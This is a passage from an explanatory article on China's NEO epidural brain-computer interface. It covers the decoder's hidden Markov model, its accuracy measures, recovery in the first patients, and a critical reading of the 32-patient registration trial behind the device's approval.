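A classifier that processes each moment separately tends to flicker between "rest" and "grasp". Real grasps last for seconds, so a sudden "grasp" in the middle of a long rest is more likely to be noise than a real attempt. To account for this, NEO's software uses a hidden Markov model. The model assumes that the patient is always in one of two states, rest or grasp, which the software can't observe directly, and that the next state depends only on the current one.

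At each step the model first calculates how probable a grasp was before the new signal arrived, allowing for the chance that the patient has just switched. It then adjusts that probability according to the new evidence:

new probability of grasp ∝ evidence for grasp × (chance of staying in grasp × old probability of grasp + chance of switching to grasp × old probability of rest)

The model does the same sum for rest and scales the two results so that they add up to 1.

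Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose the patient has a 95% chance of staying in the same state from one window to the next, and the probability of a grasp starts at 2%. The next window's signal is four times as likely during a grasp as during rest. If the two states were equally likely beforehand, that window alone would give an 80% probability of a grasp.

The model reaches a much lower figure. Before using the new signal, it calculates the probability of a grasp as 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or 6.8%. Weighting by the evidence gives 4 × 0.068 = 0.272 for a grasp against 0.932 for rest, so the new probability is 0.272 ÷ 1.204, or about 23%. A second window with the same evidence raises it to 58%. If the second window had pointed to rest just as strongly, the probability would have fallen to 8%.

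Liu and colleagues require a probability above 80% before the system changes state. They also smooth the model's output by adding 70% of the previous value to 30% of the new one. They set the threshold and the smoothing weights for this patient using recorded data. The table continues the example with the same evidence at every step. It assumes that the smoothing carries over from one step to the next and that the threshold applies to the smoothed value.

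| Window | Probability of grasp from the model | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 23% | 8% |
| 2 | 58% | 23% |
| 3 | 84% | 41% |
| 4 | 94% | 57% |
| 5 | 97% | 69% |
| 6 | 98% | 78% |
| 7 | 98% | 84% |

Without smoothing, the model's output would pass the threshold at the third window, but smoothing delays this to the seventh. At ten decisions a second, the glove would start to close after 0.7 seconds. Lower settings would make the glove respond faster but also make it more likely to close by mistake.

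The actual chances of switching came from sessions in which the patient grasped objects freely, so they reflect how long he tended to hold on. The evidence came from the logistic regression. The model treats each window as independent evidence, which probably overstates how much new information each one adds. If each decision uses half a second of signal, like the training examples, a brief burst of noise appears in five decisions in a row and is counted five times, which is a good reason to have the extra smoothing as well.

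### From probability to glove

Once the probability of a grasp passes the threshold, the computer signals the air-driven glove to close. A bar on the screen shows the decoder's confidence, so the patient can see whether his effort is working before the glove moves.

The preprint describes the glove as opening when the patient imagines relaxing in one passage, and when he stops imagining the grasp in another. The decoder has only two states, rest and grasp, so in both cases the glove probably opens when his brain activity looks like rest. This means he has to keep imagining the grasp while he carries a cup, even though the fast activity fades after the first second or two. The Markov model helps by keeping the glove closed when the signal weakens briefly.

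After each release, the software pauses decoding for three seconds. The brain produces a response when an imagined movement ends, and the decoder could mistake it for a new grasp. The pause prevents this error, but a patient who drops something has to wait before trying again.

### What 94% accuracy means

After calibration, the decoder classified 94% of the signal segments correctly. *Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China* (2026) also reports accuracies above 90% for the first patient, but gives no chance level. Liu and colleagues report a chance level of 77%.

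The paper doesn't explain the 77% figure, but it matches the share of rest in the training data, since each trial supplied 1.5 seconds of imagined grasping and 5 seconds of rest. A program that always output "rest" would be right 77% of the time without using any brain signals, but it would never close the glove.

Two decoders with 94% accuracy could be very different to use, depending on which mistakes they make. In 100 typical segments, 77 would be rest and 23 would be grasping, and a decoder with that accuracy would get six wrong. If all six were missed grasps, it would miss about a quarter of the grasping segments. If all six were false alarms, it would be wrong in about 8% of the rest segments. At ten decisions a second, that would mean nearly 50 false signals to close the glove in a minute of rest, before any smoothing.

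The F1 score is more informative. It combines precision, the share of detected grasps that were real, with recall, the share of real grasps that the decoder detected. Suppose a patient attempts ten grasps, and the decoder detects nine of them but also closes the glove three times when it shouldn't. Precision is 9 out of 12, or 0.75, and recall is 9 out of 10, or 0.9. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 ÷ (0.75 + 0.9), or about 0.82. Correctly detected rest adds nothing to the score, so a decoder that always predicts rest scores poorly.

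Liu and colleagues counted a grasp as detected if the decoder responded between half a second before it began and two seconds after. They counted another detection during the same grasp as a false alarm. They don't say how they treated detections during rest, but these presumably counted as false alarms too, because random guessing scored only about 0.09 in their simulations.

### The scores over nine months

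The first patient's F1 score was 0.8 right after calibration. It passed 0.9 after three months and averaged 0.91 over nine months of home use, although the chart of the scores covers only seven months. An F1 of 0.91 could mean that the decoder detected 10 of 11 attempted grasps and closed the glove once by mistake. This is good enough to be useful, but a person who picks things up all day would notice the errors.

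The team also tested scalp recordings from the same man. F1 was 0.16 with these, against a chance level of 0.07, and 0.90 with the implant. This is strong evidence that, in this patient, the implant gave the decoder useful information that an ordinary electrode cap did not. The cap's electrodes were about 4 cm apart, and one of the decoder's three frequency bands is of little use on the scalp. A denser cap with a decoder designed for scalp signals might do better, but it would need to improve greatly to match the implant.

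The decoder took an average of 1.23 seconds to detect a grasp, with a standard deviation of 0.33 seconds. The team measured this from the cue on the screen, so the figure includes the time the patient took to notice the cue and start imagining the movement. It apparently leaves out the time the glove takes to inflate. If the average covers only successful detections, it also leaves out the slowest attempts, since anything later than two seconds counted as a miss. According to the team, scalp-based systems that rely on imagined movement usually have a delay of 2 to 5 seconds.

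### Chewing and the two simpler methods

Electrical signals from the jaw muscles can be strong enough to interfere with brain recordings, which is a problem for a device meant to help people eat. The team recorded the patient chewing and compared their decoder with two widely used alternatives.

The linear method splits the signal into nine bands below 150 Hz. It takes each band's values from seven channels at five moments and feeds the resulting 315 numbers into a logistic regression. The other method, common spatial patterns, uses the same three bands as NEO's decoder and finds weighted combinations of channels whose power differs most between rest and grasping. The team kept 16 of these combinations. Both methods had a false activation rate of 100% during chewing, compared with 20% for the Riemannian decoder.

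The difference seems to come from the pattern of power across the contacts. Chewing adds power, as an imagined grasp does in the highest band, but distributes it differently. Chewing overlapped heavily with imagined grasping in the linear features. In the Riemannian features it fell between grasping and rest, which also explains why some false activations remained. The decoder's calibration data included no chewing, so adding examples might reduce false activations further.

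Liu and colleagues don't define the false activation rate. The 20% could be the share of chewing episodes in which the glove closed or the share of time for which the decoder indicated a grasp. A false grasp does little harm if the patient is already holding a fork, but it matters more when he is reaching for a cup or trying to put the fork down.

The Riemannian method was also more stable over the months than either alternative. But the team chose the alternatives and ran the comparison themselves, and they describe the hidden Markov model only as part of their own decoder. The patient also practised for months with feedback from the Riemannian decoder, so his brain signals may have adapted to it. *An adaptive closed-loop ECoG decoder for long-term and stable bimanual control* (Moly, Costecalde and colleagues, 2022) notes that decoders often do worse in live use when calibrated on recordings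 made without feedback. A fairer test would let a patient practise with each method in turn.

Moly and colleagues' own results also weaken the idea that months of stability require Riemannian geometry. They worked in Grenoble with a 29-year-old man who had a complete spinal cord injury at C4–C5 and, like NEO's patients, electrodes on the dura. Their decoder used a hidden Markov model to select among linear models, one for each type of movement, and updated itself as he used it during calibration. The team then left it unchanged, and it kept working for more than five months with an exoskeleton and more than six and a half with a virtual body on a screen.

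### One patient and one command

These decoding results all come from one man. The team chose the frequency bands, threshold and smoothing using his data, and he trained for 100 sessions of one to three hours. Another patient's signal might be weaker, or the contacts might be less well positioned over the hand area. Quick recalibration should help, but these results can't show how much scores vary between people.

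The task was also about as simple as a BCI task can be, since the decoder chooses between two states and the glove applies the same grip each time. Moly and colleagues cite an earlier implant under the skull that also gave a single command, and it worked as a brain-controlled switch for 36 months. Their patient controlled eight dimensions of movement across two arms, though not all at once. Signals from the dura can therefore support more than NEO's single command, at least with different hardware and a more elaborate decoder.

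The Tsinghua group has since worked on finer control, although the approved use is still the glove. HongLabTHU's public repository *NEO-cursor8D* contains code for a later paper on moving a cursor in two dimensions with the epidural implant. Moving a cursor requires a direction as well as a decision to move, so the decoder has to extract considerably more from the signal than it does for a grasp.

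## What the first patients regained

The first person to receive NEO was a man in his fifties who had been unable to use his hands for more than ten years. Within three months of the operation he could drink while wearing the glove. After nine months of training he could also pick up objects with his bare right hand, faster and more reliably than before. The glove's help ends when he takes it off, but the improvement in his bare hand is a change in the man himself, and its cause is much harder to establish.

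### How the glove closes a hand

The first patient wore a soft, air-driven glove, made by a company called Fubo, on his right hand. Such gloves usually have a flexible air chamber along the back of each finger. The side next to the finger can't stretch but the outer side can, so the chamber curls when a pump fills it, bending the finger. Releasing the air lets the finger straighten. *NeuroFlex*, a 2025 paper on a glove controlled by signals recorded from the scalp, points out that rigid devices tend to be cumbersome, which puts patients off using them. This is one reason designers like soft gloves.

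The glove provides the grip, so even a patient whose fingers are limp can hold a cup. It also opens the hand when the patient wants to let go, which helps if the fingers have become stiff. Any nerve fibres that still work carry the sensation of this movement towards the brain, and the team that treated the first patient thinks this sensation is important for recovery.

The first commercial patient, a man named Xu, can pick things up and pour water with the glove. He would like a lighter one that he could wear outdoors, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*. He also wants to move each finger separately, which would require a better decoder as well as a better glove.

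### Eating and drinking with the system

A car accident had left the first patient with a complete (grade A) injury at C4. He could raise his right forearm part of the way but, according to the team's preprint, could not grasp, hold or pinch. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, gave his age as 54 and reported that he could drink using the glove after three months of training.

About six months after the operation, on days 181 to 185, the team tested how much the system helped. The man had ten seconds to move an object from the middle of a 3 × 3 grid to one of the eight squares around it. He succeeded every time with the system and in 35% of attempts without it. A camera above the table tracked his hand. With the glove, his hand spent most of its time at the start and the target, as it would if he picked the object up, carried it straight across and put it down. Without the glove,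 his hand lingered at the start, so he probably failed most often because he couldn't pick the object up.

The difference between his results on the two versions of the test is good evidence that the system helps while he wears it. He did both within a few days, so months of practice can't explain the difference. By day 267 he could also eat with a customised fork and drink from a plastic bottle or a glass at home, none of which he could do before the implant.

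But the test compares the whole system with no help, so it can't show how much the implant adds to the glove. A person who can speak could close a powered glove by voice command, and some people have enough forearm muscle activity to control a device with it. Thorsen, Dalla Costa and colleagues (2013), in *A Noninvasive Neuroprosthesis Augments Hand Grasp Force*, used muscle signals to control electrical stimulation of the hand in 27 people with injuries between C5 and C7, without surgery. With NEO, the patient closes the hand by trying to close it, which may feel more natural than such methods and doesn't occupy another muscle or the voice. A direct comparison would be needed to show whether this makes daily tasks easier.

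### What the bare hand could do

The man's 35% success rate may already include some recovery, since someone who couldn't grasp at all would hardly have managed it. The rate does not measure his ability before the implant. The team measured his recovery with strength tests and the Action Research Arm Test (ARAT).

In the strength test, an examiner grades five key muscles in each arm from 0 (no contraction) to 5 (normal), for a maximum of 50 across both arms. The man's gains over nine months were real but modest. His strength score rose by 5 points, mostly in muscles served by spinal segments C5 to C8, which could mean an improvement of one grade in each of five muscles. His sensation score peaked at 11 points above its starting level in the fifth month and ended 8 points above it.

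The preprint's summary reports a 27-point rise in ARAT, combining 16 points in the right hand, which wore the glove, and 11 in the left, which did not. Each arm is scored out of 57, so the total of 27 is out of 114. Neuracle's 6-point threshold applies to one hand, so it should be compared with the 16-point gain, which is still large for one person. That gain came mainly from the grasping tasks, which include lifting blocks. In the fifth month he lifted a 5 cm wooden block in 3.9 seconds, down from 6.1 seconds in the third month, and lifted a 7.5 cm block for the first time.

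How well he could grasp before surgery is less clear. The team writes that the injury had made grasping impossible, but also that he was faster and more successful with the 5 cm block than before surgery, which implies that he could already lift it sometimes. The preprint mentions a preoperative test only for the grasping part of ARAT, so the baseline for the full score might come from after the operation.

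Better wrist movement could also account for some of the gain. When a person bends the wrist back, the finger tendons tighten and the fingers curl. Many people with paralysed fingers use this movement, called a tenodesis grip, to pick things up. The first patient's motor level moved from C5 to C6, which requires the muscles that bend the wrist back to be strong enough to lift the hand against gravity. He could therefore have gained a stronger grip with little recovery in the fingers themselves. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because he could later do things that need separate control of the fingers.

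Wang Yihe, a neurosurgeon at Xuanwu Hospital, described the man's later progress in *植入脑机接口一年后* (2026), by the Chinese health-news outlet Jianwen Consulting (健闻咨询), which calls the man Lao Yang. Six months after the operation he could lift a small wine cup between two fingers, and more recently he could pinch a sheet of paper between thumb and forefinger. Wang also said that the man's legs could now move and that he could feel when his bladder and bowels were full. A Neuracle manager told Yicai that the man could lift his legs in a simple way and shift his body in bed at night. The preprint covers neither his legs nor his bladder, so the only descriptions of these changes are second-hand.

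### Testing the route from hand to brain

Strength tests and ARAT depend partly on how hard the patient tries and how the examiner judges the result. To get a more objective measure, the team recorded somatosensory evoked potentials (SEPs), the brain's electrical responses to stimulation of a nerve. They passed a small current through the skin over a nerve in the right arm, and the signal travelled through the spinal cord to the brain, where NEO's own contacts picked it up. A stronger response can mean that more of the signal is getting through the injury.

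The team tested three nerves that enter the spinal cord at different but overlapping levels. They expected little change for the radial nerve, which connects mostly above the damaged region. They expected the most improvement for the median nerve, which connects near the segments where the man still had some function. They expected a smaller change for the ulnar nerve, which connects further down.

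The results largely matched. At contact number 5, which gave the strongest and most stable responses, the peak after median nerve stimulation rose by 12.2 microvolts over nine months, compared with 1.6 for the radial nerve. The peak is a single point on the wave. The average over the early part of the response, from 15 to 35 milliseconds after the pulse, rose by at most 5.0 microvolts at any contact. For the ulnar nerve, only the later part of the response grew significantly.

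The difference between the nerves is the most useful part of this evidence, because the radial response should have grown too if the contacts had simply settled closer to the dura or the brain had become more responsive overall. But the electrodes are on the brain's side of the injury, so they can't show where along the route the signal became stronger. The median nerve carries feeling from the thumb, forefinger and middle finger, which the man exercised for months. The part of his cortex that receives this feeling might have started to respond more strongly even if the cord carried no more of the signal than before. Recording the same pulse at the top of the spinal cord, before it reaches the cortex, would help to show whether the cord or the cortex had changed. SEPs also test only the sensory signals travelling up to the brain, not the motor signals needed for a voluntary grasp.

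### A drop in the scores

In the sixth month the man took baclofen, which reduces muscle spasms, and pregabalin, which doctors use for nerve pain. Both dampen activity in the nervous system. His strength and sensation scores fell suddenly, then recovered when he stopped. The SEPs changed less, so the team argues that they are a better guide to the state of the spinal cord in patients who take such drugs.

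The episode also shows that medication can easily change the other scores. If a patient takes a drug like this at the first test and has stopped by the last, the scores could rise without any repair. The team's test with the grid came at almost the same time as the drop, which is linked to the sixth month in the text but appears at the seventh in the charts. The drugs may therefore have lowered the success rate without the glove to 35%, which would make the system's contribution look larger than usual.

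### How the injured cord might recover

The team's explanation is that two signals meet at the injury. When the man tries to grasp, his motor cortex sends a command down the spinal cord. The glove then closes his hand, and the sensation of the movement travels up from his fingers. Without the glove, his attempt would produce little movement and therefore little sensation. With NEO he gets both signals repeatedly, and the team thinks this strengthens the surviving connections between brain and hand.

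The idea draws on Hebbian theory, which holds that nerve cells strengthen their connections when they are repeatedly active together. Wang said that researchers are still exploring the mechanism and currently suspect that the spinal cord reorganises. Mao Ying of Huashan Hospital puts more emphasis on the brain, and told Fudan University that its circuits still exist and can form again after implantation and intensive training. The two accounts are compatible, but the SEP results don't show which is right.

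NEO's delay is a problem for the team's version. Connections between nerve cells generally change most when the cells are active within a small fraction of a second of each other. The glove usually starts to close more than a second after the cue, by which time the burst of fast activity in the motor cortex has begun to fade. The man keeps imagining the grasp while he holds an object, so the command and the sensation probably still overlap, but perhaps not when the command is strongest. The team could test this by varying the glove's delay and checking whether recovery slows.

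Most earlier attempts to produce recovery with a BCI also used electrical stimulation of the limbs or spinal cord. The team argues that the first patient's progress shows a patient's own signals can be enough without stimulation. But research on stimulation has a longer history, and it suggests that recovery requires surviving nerve fibres.

### Nerve fibres that survived the injury

Doctors judge whether a spinal cord injury is complete by what the patient can feel and move, so a cord with a "complete" injury may still be partly intact. In *Neurorestorative interventions involving bioelectronic implants after spinal cord injury* (2019), Cho, Squair and colleagues explain that most injuries leave bridges of healthy tissue, with fibres that still connect to the cord below the injury. These fibres often do nothing, for reasons that remain unclear.

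The first patient certainly had some surviving connections. He kept partial function in segments C5 to C7, and the median nerve already produced a response in his brain in the first month. Strengthening an existing route through the injury could have been enough, so he did not need to grow a new one.

Such fibres can remain usable for a long time. Cho and colleagues describe studies in which continuous electrical stimulation of the lower spinal cord immediately gave people some voluntary control over paralysed leg muscles, in some cases more than ten years after the injury. In rats, control returned under stimulation and drugs even when less than 10% of the tissue had survived, but the surviving fibres produced no detectable muscle contraction once the treatment was off. Recovery without stimulation is therefore more surprising in the legs, where no function remained, than in the first patient's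 arm, where some did.

Surviving fibres are compatible with the team's explanation, but they also make a simpler one possible, which is that ordinary practice might have strengthened the same connections without an implant.

### Was it the training?

The man spent between 100 and 300 hours in training sessions trying to grasp things. Few people practice that much ten years after an injury, when most have long since finished formal rehabilitation. He had presumably stopped improving by then, so spontaneous recovery is an unlikely cause. But he might also have improved with the same amount of practice using a glove that closed on a timer.

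He also became familiar with the tests. The team measured his ARAT score repeatedly, and his training was largely picking up objects and moving them across a table, which is much of what ARAT involves. A person can improve at this by finding a better wrist angle or a better place to hold the block. That skill would be useful, but it would not show that the spinal cord had changed. This objection applies less to the strength scores and SEPs.

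The left hand's 11-point gain, which the team calls surprising, is harder to explain on the team's account. The patients never wore the glove on that hand in this study, and NEO's contacts were over the side of the brain that mainly controls the right hand. If the gains came mainly from intention and sensation coinciding in the right hand's pathways, the left hand should have gained much less than the right. Familiarity with the test, better general fitness, a steadier trunk or a change in medication would help both hands. Exercising one limb is also known to strengthen the opposite one somewhat, because the nervous system doesn't control the two sides entirely separately.

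Subtracting the left hand's gain from the trained hand's 16-point gain leaves 5 points, a rough estimate of the effect specific to the trained hand. This assumes that everything else helped both hands equally, which may be wrong, since the left hand could have started with more or less room to improve. Still, the gap between 5 and 16 points shows how much the implant's estimated benefit depends on what would have happened without it, which can't be determined from the data because there was no control patient.

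### What larger and controlled studies can add

Thorsen and colleagues had more patients and a design that separated the two effects. Their 27 participants practised daily tasks for twelve two-hour sessions, and the researchers measured ARAT scores with and without the device, before and after the training. The difference between scores with the device on and off shows how much it helps at the time, while the change in scores without it shows what participants regained over the training. The NEO team has measured both effects in its first patient, but it can't tell from one person how typical either result is.

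To separate the effect of the BCI from the effect of practice, researchers need a comparison group that does the same amount of training with the same glove. Stroke researchers have already run trials like this. *Effects of Brain-Computer Interface-Controlled Hand Robot Training on Post-Stroke Recovery*, a 2026 meta-analysis, includes one by Cheng et al. (2020) in which both groups trained for two hours, three times a week, for six weeks. Both wore a soft robotic glove for 90 minutes of each session, but only one group controlled it with a BCI. In another trial, by Cantillo-Negrete et al. (2025), the comparison group wore a powered hand brace with a sham BCI, so the brace's movements did not depend on what the patient imagined.

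BCI training appears to help after a stroke. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes a multicentre randomised trial by Wang et al. in which arm function improved more after four weeks when patients had BCI training as well as standard therapy. According to the review, though, the comparison group had only standard therapy, so extra practice might explain part of the difference. A stroke damages the brain but leaves the spinal cord intact, so a method that helps stroke patients may not help people with neck injuries.

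A sham test with NEO seems feasible. The decoder's first calibration session already uses random feedback, so the software could in principle close the glove at times unrelated to the patient's intention. If patients recovered just as much after several months of this, the pairing of intention and sensation would not be the cause of their recovery. Patients might notice that the glove wasn't responding to their intentions, and it would be hard to ask someone with a brain implant to train for months without using it properly. A shorter sham period, followed by the real system, would reduce the second problem.

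Cho and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which rats with neck injuries practised pulling with a forelimb. The researchers stimulated the vagus nerve, which runs from the brainstem to the chest and abdomen, whenever a pull was among the strongest of the recent attempts. These rats recovered more strength than rats that only practised. The stimulation was different from anything NEO does, but the result supports the idea that a well-timed signal can make training more effective. Cho and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no clinical trial in people had yet shown robust benefits from a strategy to repair the spinal cord.

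Two recent human cases combine a BCI with stimulation. Keith Thomas, an American who broke his neck in a diving accident in 2020, regained hand movement and touch with a system that stimulates both the brain and the spinal cord, according to The Next Web (2026). Nature Asia's *Restoring hand movement and sensation after paralysis* (2026) reports that some of the benefits continued with the device off. In Beijing, Wang Zhiming, a man with paralysed legs, received a different epidural BCI in May 2025, along with spinal stimulation and a robotic exoskeleton. His injury improved from grade A to grade C, and he can now walk with a frame, according to *那些用上脑机接口的人们* (2026), by 张铃 and 刘晓诺. Both cases make lasting recovery after a complete injury more plausible, but each again involves only one patient, and neither can show that a BCI is enough without stimulation.

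### Dong, the first patient in Shanghai

Dong, whom Yicai calls Xiao Dong, injured his neck in a car accident in 2020 while working in Singapore. His recovery had been stalled for four years when surgeons at Huashan Hospital implanted NEO on 6 November 2024. The registration trial began six months later, so the results from its 32 patients do not include his. Fudan University reports that he trained for at least six hours a day after the operation.

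The table combines dates from Fudan University and Yicai, and lists separately what he did with and without the system.

| Time | What Dong did | With or without the system |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth day of training | Picked up a small wooden ball | With |
| One month after surgery | Lifted a cup and drank | With |
| Six months | Exercised with dumbbells | Not stated |
| One year | Wrote "thank you" | Without |
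| Two years | Pinched a small steel bead | Without |

A Fudan University article of 17 March 2026 gives a different date for the writing. It says Dong wrote his name and "thank you" two years after the operation, but only 16 months had passed by then. Fudan's Chinese-language newspaper had used the same wording two days earlier, so the error did not come from translation. Yicai dates the "thank you" to the first anniversary, in November 2025, which fits the timeline. Fudan's article also says he had removed his BCI device. This must mean the glove and the external unit, since the implant stayed in his head and he continued to train with it.

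He wrote with his right hand, supported by his left, and Yicai describes the characters as crooked. This is still a considerable change for a man who had been unable to grasp. At a conference on 5 December 2026, he said he could pick up balls, cylinders and steel beads with either hand without the external unit, according to Yicai's *脑机接口“临床元年”* (2026).

Like the first patient, Dong has made progress on both sides. He told Yicai that his left hand is now more agile, although his training began with the right. Neuracle's researchers later added exercises for the left hand and returned their focus to the right in September 2026. Without starting scores for each hand, it is difficult to know whether the left improved more or was always better. Dong also practises with his bare hands every day after his session with the system, so his recent gains could come from either kind of exercise.

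Dong was most surprised by the change in his bladder and bowels. He had needed a catheter after the accident but has not used one since the implant, and he has noticed changes in the temperature and feeling of his legs. The glove doesn't train any of these functions. Wang suggests they might improve along with the hand if the cord has started to carry more signals in general. But bladder function can also change with medication, infections and general health, so Dong's account is a reason to measure it in more patients.

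### Stronger hands, same daily problems

Jianwen Consulting interviewed three people who received implants in June 2025 and had trained for more than a year. One of them, whom it calls Xiao Yuan, could not lift a half-full water bottle before the operation. At a later check-up he could lift a full one to his mouth with his bare hand, and in August 2026 he lifted one full of sand. He still can't pick up chopsticks. He also began to notice a full bladder a few minutes earlier, but he had started a new medicine after a urinary infection and couldn't tell whether that was the reason.

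Bai Xin can lift a paper cup with one hand, where she used to need two, and holds her toothbrush more firmly. She can wedge chopsticks in her hand but can't eat with them, so she still straps on a spoon or fork. She feels that her back and legs are stronger, but their measured strength is still grade 1, meaning a flicker of contraction.

The third, Li Rong, gained more than ten points in a recent grip test and can now move his right thumb and two fingers slightly. That movement appeared only after about a year. He had been doing three hours of BCI training a day, visiting a rehabilitation clinic once or twice a week and practising moving between his bed and wheelchair. He most wants to pull on his own trousers, but he still can't do that with thicker ones.

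Wang said that implanted patients train for two to four hours a day on average, that some don't regain any movement of their own, and that doctors can't predict which patients will. The developers chose grasping partly because it is a relatively coarse movement and easier to recover than finer ones. Many of the things patients hope to do require more than grasping. Xiao Yuan wants enough finger movement to insert his own catheter, because he now depends on his family for it and can't go out alone.

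## The 32-patient trial behind the approval

In Neuracle's registration trial, 32 people received NEO, up from four in earlier feasibility testing. Three months after surgery, all 32 could grasp better with the glove than they could unaided before the operation. On average, they also improved with the system switched off, and the organisers reported no harm from the device. The improvement with the glove is good evidence for the use that China approved. The improvement with the system off and the safety result are harder to interpret, because the trial had no comparison group and participants had had the implant for only about five months on average when the results came out.

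### One group and 12 hospitals

Neuracle registered the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US government database, under the number NCT06990412. The trial's start date was 20 May 2025, according to Syfrah (2025), a site that reproduces the entry. Everyone in the trial received the implant, and patients, doctors and examiners all knew it. The plan was to test each person before surgery and again two, three and six months afterwards.

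The entry lists only two locations, Huashan Hospital in Shanghai and Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing. However, BiotechHunter's *A Clinical Trial to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of an Implantable...* lists 12 collaborating hospitals, from Fujian on the coast to Sichuan in the west. This matches Fudan University's account that Huashan worked with 11 partners. *Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China* gives a total of 11, perhaps because it leaves out Huashan.

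If all 12 hospitals took part, they treated fewer than three patients each on average, so most of the surgical teams had little chance to practise. This makes the results more relevant to ordinary hospitals than results from a single expert centre would be.

### Who could join

The trial admitted people who could move a hand to an object but not grip it. Candidates had to score 0 or 1 out of 3 on at least one of two ARAT tasks, grasping a ball and pouring water. The muscles that bend their fingers had to be below grade 3, too weak to move fully against gravity. But they needed at least 2 points for bringing the hand to the mouth, and at least 1 each for reaching the top and the back of the head.

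A powered glove supplies the grip that such a person lacks. But the rules didn't require a total loss of grip. Someone who could do the ball task but not the water task could qualify if their fingers were weak enough.

Several exclusions removed other possible causes of improvement. Candidates could not be taking more than 30 mg a day of baclofen, one of the two drugs that coincided with the sudden drop in the first patient's scores. Someone who cut a high dose during the trial might seem to recover. The trial also excluded anyone who had received botulinum toxin in the arm, neck or hand in the previous six months, or stem cell treatment in the past year. Botulinum toxin weakens muscles for months, so its wearing off could also look like recovery.

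Other exclusions made success more likely. The trial excluded people with depression, people whose pain or muscle spasms would limit their training, and anyone the investigators thought unlikely to keep to the schedule. The approval's published conditions include none of these exclusions, so some people who qualify for the product will be in worse health than the participants or less able to train for hours a day.

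The trial's results may also include people aged 61 to 65, who are too old for the approved product. The approval's written criteria for injuries are narrower too, because the trial's registered criteria set no limits on injury level or grade.

### How the trial defined success

The main measure of benefit was the "BCI-assisted ARAT grasp response rate", the share of participants whose improvement counted as a response. Three months after surgery, an examiner tested each participant with the system on and compared the score with the participant's unassisted score from before surgery.

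Neuracle did not state in the registry what would count as a response. It later used a threshold of a 6-point gain, which the trial's full protocol may well have set in advance. But a company that chooses a threshold after seeing the scores can pick one that every patient meets, and publishing the definition beforehand would have ruled that out.

The comparison also combines the glove's effect with gains from recovery or practice. A hypothetical patient might score 2 on the grasping tasks before surgery and, three months later, 6 with a bare hand and 11 with the glove. The registered measure would show a gain of 9 points, but only 5 of them would come from the glove. The other 4 would come from recovery or practice.

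Testing a person with and without the glove at the same visit would separate the two. The trial's plan made this possible, since its secondary measures included ARAT tests with the device off at three and six months. The results announced so far don't include that comparison.

### The results announced in December 2025

Doctors from the trial hospitals presented the findings at a meeting on 4 December 2025. Pandaily's *100% Success Rate* (2025), which confuses Neuracle with BrainCo, reports that all 32 participants met the main measure of benefit and used the system at home. Their grasping scores rose by 8 to 9 points on average. Without the BCI, their "total upper-limb function" rose by 10.71 points.

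Other accounts largely agree. Stock analysts 余, 陈 and 石 (2026), in *全球首个侵入式脑机接口获批，2026脑机量产元年已至*, date the 100% response rate to three months after surgery, which matches the registered plan. 建银国际证券 (2026), a Hong Kong brokerage, reports an average ARAT gain of 9 points within three months.

However, the brokerage applies its figures to 36 people, and China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026) does the same with the 100% improvement rate. Both include the four feasibility patients, who were not part of the registered trial. Those four may also have improved, but the trial's own result is that all 32 of its patients did.

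The system may not work for everyone, even though all 32 participants responded. If the true response rate were 91%, there would still be about a 5% chance of no failures in a group that size. The result is therefore consistent with a true rate from about 91% to 100%, and only for people like the participants.

The result is still valuable, because the detailed decoding figures the team had published came from one man. The decoder had to learn a new pattern of brain activity for each of the 32 participants, from contacts that different surgeons had placed, and it worked well enough for all of them to benefit. The result is less informative about the decoder's accuracy, because the usual ARAT rules allow up to a minute for each task, so a patient whose glove missed the first attempt could generally try again.

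### How large the gains were

The 8 to 9 points probably refer to the grasping part of ARAT, since the registered measure uses a "grasp score". This part has six tasks (lifting four wooden blocks, a ball and a sharpening stone) and a maximum score of 18. The brokerage's wording, however, suggests the full 57-point test.

The scale behind the 10.71 points is even less certain. It could be ARAT for one arm or both, or the arm strength score from the standard spinal injury examination, which the trial also measured. The table shows how much the choice of scale matters.

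| Result | Possible scale | Maximum | Gain as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 points, with the system | Grasping part of ARAT | 18 | 44–50% |
| 8–9 points, with the system | Full ARAT, one arm | 57 | 14–16% |
| 10.71 points, without it | Full ARAT, one arm | 57 | 19% |
| 10.71 points, without it | Full ARAT, both arms | 114 | 9% |
| 10.71 points, without it | Strength, both arms | 50 | 21% |

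Stroke researchers commonly treat about 5.7 points on the full test, a tenth of the scale, as the smallest change that matters to someone whose stroke was long ago. Estimates for the first weeks after a stroke are higher, at 12 to 17 points. These thresholds are only a rough guide here because none of them comes from people with spinal cord injuries.

The gain with the glove passes the lower threshold on either scale, and it is large if it comes from the six grasping tasks. A patient could gain 8 points by completing, slowly or with difficulty, four tasks that were impossible before. Glove users would also struggle to get the top score of 3 on a task, which under the usual rules requires finishing it normally within about five seconds. If 2 was the practical limit for each task, the highest possible score with the glove was 12 out of 18, and an average gain of 8 to 9 points would be close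 to the largest the test could record.

Whether the 10.71-point gain without the glove passes the threshold depends on whether the score covers one arm or both. In one arm, the gain is nearly twice the threshold, but across two it is about 5.4 points per arm, just below the threshold. The score could realistically cover both arms, since the first patient's 27-point gain did. If so, the trial's average gain was well under half of his, though over a shorter period.

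The average also doesn't show how much the gains varied between patients. Fudan University reports that "some" patients showed clear signs of neural plasticity without the device, which suggests that others did not. If 12 of the 32 had gained nothing, for example, the other 20 would have gained an average of 17 points. Someone considering the operation would want to know the chance of regaining movement as well as the average amount.

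The average gain of 10.71 also doesn't quite fit a trial of 32 patients. ARAT and strength scores are whole numbers, so the patients' total gain must be one too. A total of 342 points gives an average of 10.69, and 343 gives 10.72. No total gives 10.71 with ordinary rounding, although one would with 31 or 28 patients. Somebody may have cut off the extra digits or subtracted one rounded average from another, but a few participants' scores could also be missing from the average.

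### What a trial with one group can show

A trial like this can show that the glove helps without a separate control group, because each participant can serve as their own control, provided the tests with and without the glove take place close together. If a person's injury has been stable for months, recovery would not explain a grip that appears only when the glove is on.

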